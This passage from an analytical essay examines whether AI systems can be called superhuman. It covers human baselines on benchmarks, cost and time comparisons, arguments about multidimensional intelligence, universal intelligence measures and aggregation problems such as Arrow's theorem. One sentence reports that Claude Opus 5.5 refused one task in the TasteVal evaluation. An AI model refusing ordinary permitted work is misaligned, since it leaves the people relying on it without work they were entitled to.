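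*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks from 2019, shows why these details matter. Microsoft's DeBERTa model averaged 90.3 on it, against 89.8 for people. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that AI still wasn't ahead on every task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores came from.

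On almost every task, people answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test. People scored 89% and the best system 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 questions typically varies by about 3 points from sample to sample, so the system's lead may be due to chance.

Human scores also differed in whether they measured individuals or groups. For six of the tasks, SuperGLUE trained crowdworkers on practice questions, kept those who did at least as well as the median worker, and took a majority vote of five for each answer. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score of 80% was an average of individual scores. Voting can raise scores substantially. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their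 majority vote is right 94% of the time. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller.

Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the lowest rate may help explain why people lost by up to 4.7 points on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task. That's plausible, but low pay can't explain every loss. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, workers earned $17 an hour for the main task and voted in groups of five, but still finished 2.4 points behind the best system.

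The answer key was wrong for some questions. One question was whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the passage just before it, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer was yes. A careful reader would lose a point on this question, while a system trained on similar data might learn whatever pattern produced the error. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the scores gave no real evidence of superhuman ability, but also didn't show that people were still better.

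### Time, effort and cost

In 2024 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks for both AI agents and human experts. The agents were well ahead when both had two hours per task, but the experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and clearly ahead at 32. Whether AI outperformed experts on these tasks therefore depended on the time limit, probably because the agents produced a decent first attempt quickly and then improved it slowly.

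*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a narrower skill, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Each of its eight tasks allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. A separate AI agent wrote all the code for both people and models, so programming skill didn't count. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to design or interpret experiments.

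The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model gets a 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. For the quality of the final result, it averaged 1.14 on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1. Its advantage in these runs was therefore large for someone short of computing time but modest for someone who only wanted the best result.

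Opus 5.5 was compared with the best expert attempt on each task, a lower bar than it sounds because 24 experts and eight tasks meant only about three attempts per task. The best of three random draws falls, on average, at the 75th percentile of the group it comes from, so Opus 5.5 beat something like a good attempt by a well-qualified researcher. Its own score was an average over six runs per task, so it did not benefit from counting only the best attempt.

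How much a model thinks can also determine whether it beats the experts. Claude Opus 5.0 had a ratio of 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. It reached 2.11 when Jaffe and Sherburn also made it keep thinking between experiments. The 0.58 is clearly below the expert baseline and the 2.11 is clearly above it, but the two middle figures are too uncertain to distinguish from a tie.

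An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run the model 32 times and keep the best result. Comparing one attempt each is a reasonable way to measure skill, but a manager deciding who gets the work should probably compare equal budgets, which would favour the model even more.

Unlike on RE-Bench, more time didn't reverse the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs off at various points from 10 hours of computing upwards, Opus 5.5's ratio stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. They also saw no clear sign that a budget beyond 40 hours would have put the experts ahead. Clear feedback may have mattered more. When they hid the scoring rule from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the rule, so it is unknown how much their scores would have fallen without it,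 and with only four tasks, Opus 5.0's drop could be due to chance.

Experts did better than models at choosing between research proposals, which is a different part of the same job. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and scored the models by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. But this scoring favors humans, because a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

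### A representative sample of adults

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a more systematic human baseline in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide cognition into ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

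An AI system would take several tests of each ability, ideally private ones that it couldn't have seen in training. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma) would take the same tests, with the same instructions and tools. For each ability, researchers would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

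*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) presented a plan rather than results, and many of the tests didn't exist yet. When Burnell and Kelly announced the plan in March 2026, they also launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which are five of the ten abilities.

A completed profile would support claims such as "this system reasons better than 80% of adults who finished secondary school". That is a big improvement on "better than humans", as long as the tests measure the same thing in people and machines. A claim about whole people is harder to support, because few people are average at everything. Suppose a system scores at the human median in all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, it would beat only one person in 1,024 at all ten (0.5 multiplied by itself ten times).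 If they were perfectly correlated, it would beat half the sample at all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, but loosely, so the real share is somewhere in between.

At the 99th percentile in every ability, the same calculation gives between 90% and 99% of people. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as able to match almost anyone in the sample, which seems fair. They also warn that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. Among 1,000 adults, about ten would be above the 99th percentile in reasoning, quite possibly none of them a professional mathematician. The proposed baseline is therefore suitable for testing claims about ordinary adults, but not claims about experts or the best person alive.

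It also leaves out adults with less schooling. Romero and colleagues propose comparing AI with the whole world population instead. They give each question a difficulty level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's people who could answer it and B sets the size of the steps. If B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A model that can answer level 3 questions would then be doing something few people can do, even if graduate students do it well.

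Nobody has given these questions to a sample of all humanity. Romero and colleagues start from published results, including international school tests, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They tested the method by having it predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and they report small errors for their best version. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the estimates are right for people who never take such tests.

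If an AI system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures memory, and Burnell and colleagues say that people should at least get the same tools. But giving both sides the same conditions doesn't always make a comparison fair, because those conditions may suit one side better. One Useful Thing describes a study in which 149 actors playing patients exchanged text messages with either a primary care doctor or a medical AI model from Google. Human raters preferred the AI on 28 of 32 measures and called the other four a tie. Both sides had to communicate by text, as language models normally do, but most doctors aren't used to seeing patients that way.

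### One system and many specialists

Declerck and colleagues write that machines beat people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, but they use the best score that any of five systems achieved on each task. One system beat people on six tasks, another on five, and the other three on four each. Pooling the scores also hides a weakness. On one of the benchmark's diagnostic tests, people scored 76.6 and the best system scored 72.9, so the pooled result puts machines less than 4 points behind. Vega v2, the system that beat people on six tasks, scored −0.4, which is 77 points behind.

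A developer could get around this by building a router, a program that passes each question to the model most likely to answer it well. The result would count as one system if the router chose the models before anyone marked the answers. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in this way, with any built-in tools. They accept that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as with the two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. Picking the best score for each task afterwards is different, because it doesn't produce a system that anyone can use.

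Human baselines can also combine several people's scores. The 90% for experts on MMLU comes from specialists who each answer questions in their own field, so it isn't any one person's score. On a simplified quiz with ten equally weighted subjects, a specialist who scores 90% in one subject and 35% in the other nine averages 40.5%. A model that scores 86% would be 4 points below a panel of such specialists, one per subject, but more than 45 points above each member.

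The experts in TasteVal were also a panel, since no one person attempted all eight tasks. Opus 5.5, a single system, still outperformed them on average. However, it refused one task, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data instead of a failure. That makes sense for measuring skill, but an employer who needed all eight tasks done might count it as a failure.

The right human comparison depends on the claim. To show that a system is more capable than a person, researchers should compare one system with one person at a time across the same range of tasks. The system doesn't have to beat specialists in every field, because no person could do that either. A system that loses narrowly to the best specialist in every field might still be more broadly capable than anyone who has ever lived.

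A claim that AI can do a particular job better should rest on a comparison with people who do that job, working with their usual tools and enough time and pay to do it properly. Those tools now often include AI, so a test that bars experts from using it, as TasteVal did, compares the system with a kind of worker who is becoming rare. A hospital that wants to replace a whole department should compare the system with the department, because colleagues catch each other's mistakes.

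I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires comparing it with the best specialist in every field. If the claim is about AI as a technology, it's fair to pool the best models, as long as the best people are pooled too.

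## The argument that the choice of criteria decides the winner

Even if every score is valid and every human baseline is fair, a critic can still deny that anyone has won, because the winner depends on which criteria people choose. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) gave the best-known version of this argument in an essay titled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog, The Technium. He wrote that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

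Kelly imagines ranking eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and says science has found no such order. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. No person could do that, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Search engines hold billions of web pages, and people don't call them superhuman either, because humans do so many other things better.

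Spelled out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Ability has many dimensions.
2. AI leads on some of them, and people lead on others.
3. A verdict on who is better overall therefore needs criteria and weights.
4. No choice of criteria and weights is uniquely correct.
5. So no verdict of overall superiority is a plain fact.

Hardly anyone disputes that ability has many dimensions. Humans and today's AI systems each lead on some of them, but that might change. The claim that no weighting is uniquely correct faces a serious challenge from a formula meant to derive the weights from mathematics. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that defensible weightings produce different winners.

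### The center fielder

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major league center fielder is still far better than Felten, because each beats him at all of these skills. This is dominance, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much throwing matters relative to hitting.

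The example shows that having many dimensions doesn't make "better" meaningless. Kelly seems to assume this too when he predicts that AI will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction can only be true or false if it is meaningful to say that something does everything better than people.

Felten expected a long period in which machines would be better at some aspects of intelligence and people at others, with machines pulling ahead in more and more of them. He didn't say that AI was already in the center fielder's position, and his example can't show who is ahead overall during that period.

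A reader objected in a comment under the essay that we largely know the component skills of center fielding, but may not understand intelligence as well. Kelly has since made a similar point in The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition*. He compares the study of intelligence to chemistry before anyone knew the elements, and guesses that thinking has dozens or hundreds of basic components. He asked ChatGPT to draft a table of them and got 49, but expects many are missing.

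If the list is incomplete, dominance is very hard to establish, since a system that leads on all 49 could still trail on a fiftieth. Dominance still has meaning, though, and people don't always need a list to judge who is better. A scout could tell that Felten was the worse player by watching him for a week. The scout does need an agreed idea of success, which baseball provides because teams are trying to win games, so a club can estimate how many wins a strong arm is worth compared with a strong bat. Intelligence in general has no such purpose to determine how much each ability should count, although a particular job often does.

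Kelly also argues that dominance will never come, because engineers can't optimize every dimension at once and a "do everything" mind will therefore always lose to specialized ones. That may be right, but people are generalists too. A general AI system could lose to a chess engine at chess and to a calculator at arithmetic and still beat people at both. Trade-offs also apply mainly between designs with similar resources. A modern laptop, for example, is faster and lighter than one from 1995 and has more storage.

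His historical evidence is better. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. AI may not follow that pattern, because companies are now trying to build single systems that do many kinds of mental work, whereas few factory owners wanted one machine that could do many kinds of physical work.

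By February 2026, Kelly was comparing AI and people one dimension at a time. The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) divides human-like intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. He wrote that AI already greatly exceeded people in the first, had some of the second and lacked the third. These comparisons are meaningful, but they don't determine how to combine the three results into an overall judgment.

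### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that nobody can combine scores on different types of task without being arbitrary. They imagine someone trying to build a scale of general intelligence. That person would have to sort all mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure a system on every type, and combine the results. The formula might even give a low total to any system that did very badly at something important, however well it did elsewhere.

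Suppose that this scale, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, someone could always build a Model Y that is roughly as plausible and gives "a very different result". They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to sort or weigh them. Using the tasks that people care about just builds in a preference for what people are good at. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a list drawn up by dolphins would look rather different. (The AI researcher Yann LeCun has likewise called human intelligence specialized.)

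This makes a persuasive case that the number 3.56 depends on the model, but changing the model can change the scores without changing the winner. If the AI system scores 3.56 and a person scores 3 under Model X, and they score 8 and 5 under Model Y, the AI system is ahead under both. To show that the verdict depends on the model, a critic has to find a Model Y that is about as plausible as Model X and reverses the order.

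Sometimes almost every plausible choice of criteria gives the same winner. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Few would object to the stronger claim that the average adult is more capable in general than Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If people can be ahead of a machine overall without being better at everything, a machine could in principle be ahead of people in the same way.

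In the parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published a few weeks before Kelly's essay, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) apply the same argument to size and pretend to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. "Human-level largeness" might refer to height, volume, weight or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Because there are infinitely many measures, they conclude, any future machine must be larger than a human on some and smaller on others. But a cargo ship is larger than a person on every measure that anyone would use. The choice of measure could matter, though, for their example of a lamp post, which is taller than a person but also thinner.

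### An AI system with one weak domain

Most AI systems that people argue about do better than humans on some criteria and worse on others. For example, a system might perform at the 99th human percentile in mathematics, the 98th in recall and the 20th in visual reasoning. With equal weights, it averages 72.3, while a person at the 50th percentile in all three averages 50.

Now let visual reasoning carry a share v of the weight, and let mathematics and recall split the rest equally. The AI system's score is

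98.5 × (1 − v) + 20 × v = 98.5 − 78.5v,

where 98.5 is the average of 99 and 98. The person scores 50 whatever v is. The AI system is therefore ahead as long as v is below 48.5/78.5, or about 62%. Splitting the rest unequally hardly changes this, since mathematics and recall are only a point apart.

An accountancy firm would struggle to defend giving visual reasoning more than 62% of the weight, but a company that sorts parcels by sight might do it easily. Someone can also get there without mentioning weights. If the author of a test splits visual reasoning into three domains, such as reading charts, judging distances and recognizing objects, and then weights all five domains equally, visual reasoning carries 60% and the AI system wins by 51.4 to 50. With a fourth visual domain, it carries two thirds, and the AI system loses by 46.2 to 50. (This assumes that the system is at the 20th percentile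 in each.)

Using percentiles is also a choice. A percentile scale counts the step from the 50th to the 60th as equal to the step from the 89th to the 99th, although the second is over four times as large if ability follows a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations, the AI system is 2.33 above the median in mathematics, 2.05 above it in recall and 0.84 below it in visual reasoning. On that scale, it stays ahead unless visual reasoning carries more than about 72% of the weight.

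Scoring only the weakest domain reverses the result. The AI system gets 20 and the person gets 50, however good the system is at mathematics. This rule suits some jobs, such as flying a plane, where superb navigation doesn't make up for being unable to land.

Even then, the result depends on choosing a person who is not weak in any of the three abilities. Between 20% and 49% of people would probably be below the 20th percentile in at least one of them, depending on how strongly the abilities are correlated, and the AI system would beat all of those people under the same rule.

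Critics who dismiss an AI system because of one ridiculous mistake are applying something like the weakest-domain rule to everything it does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against this. Researchers have made image-recognition systems give absurd answers by altering photographs in ways people can't see, and some critics took this as proof that the systems understood nothing. But people fall for optical illusions, and those mistakes might look just as ridiculous to a being that didn't make them. An odd failure shows a blind spot, which a broadly capable system can have.

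### Looking for a neutral weighting

If mathematics could supply the weights, nobody would need to choose between the accountants and the parcel sorters. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt at this. They start from an informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

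Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, which can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions and hands out rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules, including rules with an element of chance, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
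- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns rewards only at chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which action earned a reward last time scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

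Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter regard choosing 10 as part of being intelligent, and want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for such choices.

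One criticism of universal intelligence relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but this means the measure can rank agents only because it favours some environments over others. Its users therefore need a good reason for favouring the simple ones.

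Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they note that people disagree about what "simple" means. Legg and Hutter have a partial defence. The list of environments is infinite, so weights with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero, and only finitely many environments have short descriptions. Any such weighting must therefore give very little weight to environments beyond some level of complexity. But this doesn't determine how to divide the weight among the fairly simple environments, which get most of it.

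Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to choose a reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs whose lengths K measures. Choosing one is a bit like choosing a programming language. Describing chess takes many bits in most languages, but only a few in a language with a built-in command for chess. Chess counts as "simple" in that language, so Deep Blue's score goes up.

If a program of c bits can translate one machine's programs for another, switching machines adds at most c bits to any description, and so reduces any weight by at most a factor of 2^c. But even a 10-bit translator allows a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents is rated more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems as long as the machines were simple.

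Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They used a game in which one first move earns the maximum reward forever and another earns nothing forever. They gave this game 99.9% of the weight and left the other 0.1% to the original weighting. Every environment still has some weight, so this counts as a universal weighting, and a suitable reference machine would produce it. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that happens to make the rewarded move scores above 0.999, while one that makes the unrewarded move scores below 0.001.

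Anyone can rig the ranking by choosing which move is lucky. The main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. It gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but on another machine its score can be as close to zero as one likes. Conversely, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, ranks almost at the top on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

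Leike and Hutter agree with the obvious objection that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but neither they nor anyone they cite could say what a natural one is. One earlier attempt tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, and failed because the distribution it needed doesn't exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that somebody then has to choose the standard machine. The translators would also have to be very short, since cutting every other environment to a thousandth of its weight is equivalent to adding only about 10 bits to each description. The difficulty remained in 2025, when *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* repeated that a bad choice of weights can keep AIXI from ever learning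 to act well.

Υ is also impossible to compute, because it depends on K, which nobody can compute exactly. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, and suggested that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well, because so much of the human brain is specialized for processing the human senses. So it isn't clear that a neutral weighting would favour people, and nobody has found one so far.

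### Verdicts that hold under all reasonable weights

Some weightings are better than others, even though none is uniquely correct. Leike and Hutter's mathematics allows giving 99.9% of the weight to one game, but nobody would defend that as a measure of general intelligence. This suggests looking for conclusions that hold under any weighting a sensible person might propose.

Let R be the set of weightings that the people in a dispute accept as reasonable. An AI system is then superior under all reasonable weights if

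Σ w_d·a_d > Σ w_d·h_d for every weighting w in R,

where a_d and h_d are again the AI and human levels in domain d. If R contains a single weighting, this is an ordinary comparison of averages. If R contains every possible weighting, it is dominance. Most disputes fall somewhere in between, which is why dependence on criteria is a matter of degree.

Economists developed this test for comparing countries. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest that people first agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each dimension. They exclude weightings that give everything to one dimension, because those defeat the purpose of measuring several. Infinitely many weightings remain, but a weighted average changes in a straight line as the weights change, so it's enough to check the extreme combinations.

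For the AI system with percentiles of 99, 98 and 20, the worst case is the weighting that gives visual reasoning as much as the rules allow:

| Least weight allowed for each domain | Most that visual reasoning can carry | AI score in that case (person: 50) | Visual percentile above which the AI leads under all allowed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 60% | 51.4 | 17.7 |
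| 10% | 80% | 35.7 | 37.9 |
| 0% | 100% | 20.0 | 50 |

If each domain gets at least a fifth of the weight, the AI system comes out ahead however the remaining weight is divided. If a domain can count for as little as a tenth, the winner depends on the weights chosen. Improving the system's visual reasoning to the 38th percentile would put it ahead even with that lower minimum, though it would still be worse at visual reasoning than the median person.

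Real comparisons often depend less on the choice of weights than critics of averages suggest. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, gives equal weight to health, education and income. *Rank robustness of composite indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) tested how much its rankings depend on those weights. By Seth and McGillivray's account, nearly 70% of the comparisons between pairs of countries stayed the same whatever the weights, and over 90% did when each weight was kept between a quarter and a half.

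Comparisons between AI and people would probably pass this test less often than comparisons between countries. Health, education and income tend to go together, so one country often leads another on all three, whereas jagged AI systems are very strong in some domains and very weak in others. Rankings are also more fragile when the contest is close. Among the top ten countries in the 2014 index, only seven of the 45 pairs kept the same order under all weights. Another study that Seth and McGillivray cite found that changing the weights, the scales and the method of combining scores all at once could reverse nearly 75% of comparisons. In the three-domain example, the weakest-domain rule likewise reverses the verdict, whatever limits people put on the weights. Anyone who claims superiority under all reasonable weights should therefore state which scales and rules they assume.

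People will argue about R instead, but they will have less to disagree about. Dominitz and Manski describe a similar situation in decision theory, where nearly everyone agrees on rejecting an option that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. There are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no single best one. People comparing AI with humans can likewise agree on the clear cases and, for the others, report the weight at which the verdict changes. In the example, the accountants and the parcel sorters can both use the result that the AI system is ahead unless visual reasoning counts for more than 62%.

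## Combining many domains into one number

Weighing one domain against another makes sense only if scores from different tests can be added together. In an invented example, an AI system and a person take a mathematics test and a drawing test, each marked out of 100. The examiners then decide to mark drawing out of 200, so they double everyone's drawing score.

| | Mathematics (of 100) | Drawing (of 100) | Average | Drawing (of 200) | New average |
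|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 80 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Person | 50 | 60 | 55 | 120 | 85 |

The AI system leads by 5 points before the change and trails by 5 afterwards, although neither its performance nor the humans' has changed. Both averages give the two tests equal weight. A weight therefore means little until someone decides how many points on one test are worth a point on the other.

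### Scale types

*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) distinguishes three types of scale according to how much the numbers can change without changing the information in them.

On an ordinal scale, only the order counts. A judge who ranks three poems can label them 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, with the same meaning. On an interval scale, the size of the differences also counts. The step from 20°C to 30°C is as large as the step from 30°C to 40°C, but 40°C isn't twice as hot as 20°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a forty-minute task takes twice as long as a twenty-minute one.

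We can replace a score u with any order-preserving function of u on an ordinal scale, with au + b on an interval scale, and with au on a ratio scale, where a is positive.

Changing b, the constant added to every score on a test, doesn't change the winner under an ordinary average. If every drawing score rose by 10, both averages would rise by 5. But changing a, the multiplier, on only one test can reverse the result, as the table shows. The geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the product of the scores, keeps the same winner when a changes. It gives the AI system 56.6 and the person 54.8, and doubling the drawing scores multiplies both results by the same amount. However, it requires scores with a true zero. If 20 of the original drawing marks were given just for attendance, removing them would lower the AI system's drawing score to 20 and the person's to 40, and the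 person would win by 44.7 to 40.

A benchmark's percentage score measures the number of right answers on a ratio scale, but it may measure ability only on an ordinal scale. A pupil who gets 80% probably knows more mathematics than one who gets 40%, but not necessarily twice as much.

### Arrow's theorem

Another approach is to ignore the size of each lead and use only the order of the competitors in each domain. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was studying how a society could combine its members' preferences, proved that rules of this kind have a serious problem. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to scientific theories by treating criteria such as simplicity and accuracy as voters that each rank the theories. Domains of ability can be treated as voters in the same way.

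Arrow proposed four conditions for a good rule and also required the result to be a complete and consistent ranking. He proved that no rule can meet all of these requirements once there are three or more competitors. Something has to go, and each choice has a price:

| Requirement | Meaning here | How to give it up | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever the rankings in each domain are | Allow only rankings that fit some common pattern | The rule may fail when a new test or competitor breaks the pattern |
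| Weak Pareto | Whoever leads in every domain leads overall | Let someone who trails in every domain win | The verdict contradicts dominance |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two competitors depends only on how each domain ranks those two | Average each competitor's ranks | Adding a third competitor can reverse the order of the first two |
| Non-dictatorship | No single domain always decides | Let one domain decide | The other domains can at most break ties |
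| Complete, consistent ranking | The rule orders all competitors without going in circles | Accept circles, or leave mixed cases undecided | There may be no winner |

The objection from Arrow's theorem is different from the one about weights. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that science has no single algorithm for choosing between theories, because reasonable scientists can weigh simplicity and accuracy differently. Okasha points out that Kuhn's argument leaves too many acceptable algorithms, whereas Arrow's theorem may leave none. If many methods are acceptable, people can at least look for verdicts that all of them produce.

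*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a circle in published results for three older language models. On a test of formal logic, the order from best to worst was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 for accuracy, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 for speed, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 for brevity of output. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. A search through sets of three criteria found such circles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

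Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a comparison of one AI system with one person, because there are only two competitors. Counting the domains in which each leads then meets all of Arrow's requirements, but it ignores how large each lead is.

A claim about humans in general involves more than one person, so circular rankings become possible again. Suppose the ranking from best to worst is AI system, lawyer, nurse in mathematics; lawyer, nurse, AI system in writing; and nurse, AI system, lawyer in visual reasoning. The AI system then beats the lawyer in two of the three domains, the lawyer beats the nurse in two, and the nurse beats the AI system in two.

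Gordienko and colleagues think it is unreasonable to require a benchmark's rule to work for every possible pattern of rankings, because criteria often trade off in predictable ways. Suppose models can be lined up from small and fast to large and accurate, and each criterion ranks one point on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. A majority vote among the criteria then never produces a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, if ties are broken consistently. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and criteria, and 1,426 met one version of this condition in all 57 subjects. So Arrow's theorem doesn't make every combined ranking impossible, but most of the combinations tested failed the condition in at least one subject.

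### When an extra competitor changes the order

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, divide benchmarks into ordinal ones, which use only ranks, and cardinal ones, which average scores. They show what can go wrong with an ordinal benchmark when three models compete on nine tasks:

- on four tasks, the order is 1, 2, 3;
- on three tasks, it is 2, 3, 1;
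- on two tasks, it is 3, 1, 2.

Each time one model outranks another on a task, it gets a win. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. A fourth model then joins and places third, second and fourth on the three groups of tasks. It loses to model 1 on six tasks and to model 2 on all nine. Model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, although the two have the same results against each other as before. (Zhang and Hardt count 17 wins for model 1, which gives the same order.)

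The same thing happens on real benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt changed the order of the top fifth of models on the HELM language tests by adding weaker models to the comparison. Similarly, a system could overtake a human expert in a ranking because somebody added a third competitor.

Cardinal benchmarks avoid this problem because adding a model doesn't change anyone's average score. But the average is meaningful only if a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt tested this by replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which squeezes the models' scores together without changing which model is better at the task. This is much like changing the units of the drawing test, and it reordered the models on a popular leaderboard.

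In a comparison of seven cardinal benchmarks, which combine scores, and eleven ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, researchers found a trade-off between diversity and stability. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, and stability is how well the results hold up under irrelevant changes. The most stable benchmark would repeat one task many times. A claim of superiority across domains calls for diverse tests, which tend to produce the least stable totals.

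### Domains with different types of scale

A ranking of poems from one test can't simply be averaged with the minutes taken on another. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. It divides the dimensions into groups, each with its own type of scale, and allows no comparisons between groups. If relabelling the numbers within a group must not change the verdict, and a few conditions much like Arrow's also hold, every possible rule ignores all but one group.

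One option is to drop the continuity condition, which requires that tiny changes in scores not overturn a clear verdict. The examiners could then rank everyone by mathematics first and use poetry only to break ties, but the smallest lead in mathematics would outweigh any lead in poetry. Another option is to allow comparisons between groups, but Hedden and Nebel find these hard to make sense of. For example, they think it "seems nonsensical" to ask whether someone has more knowledge than pleasure.

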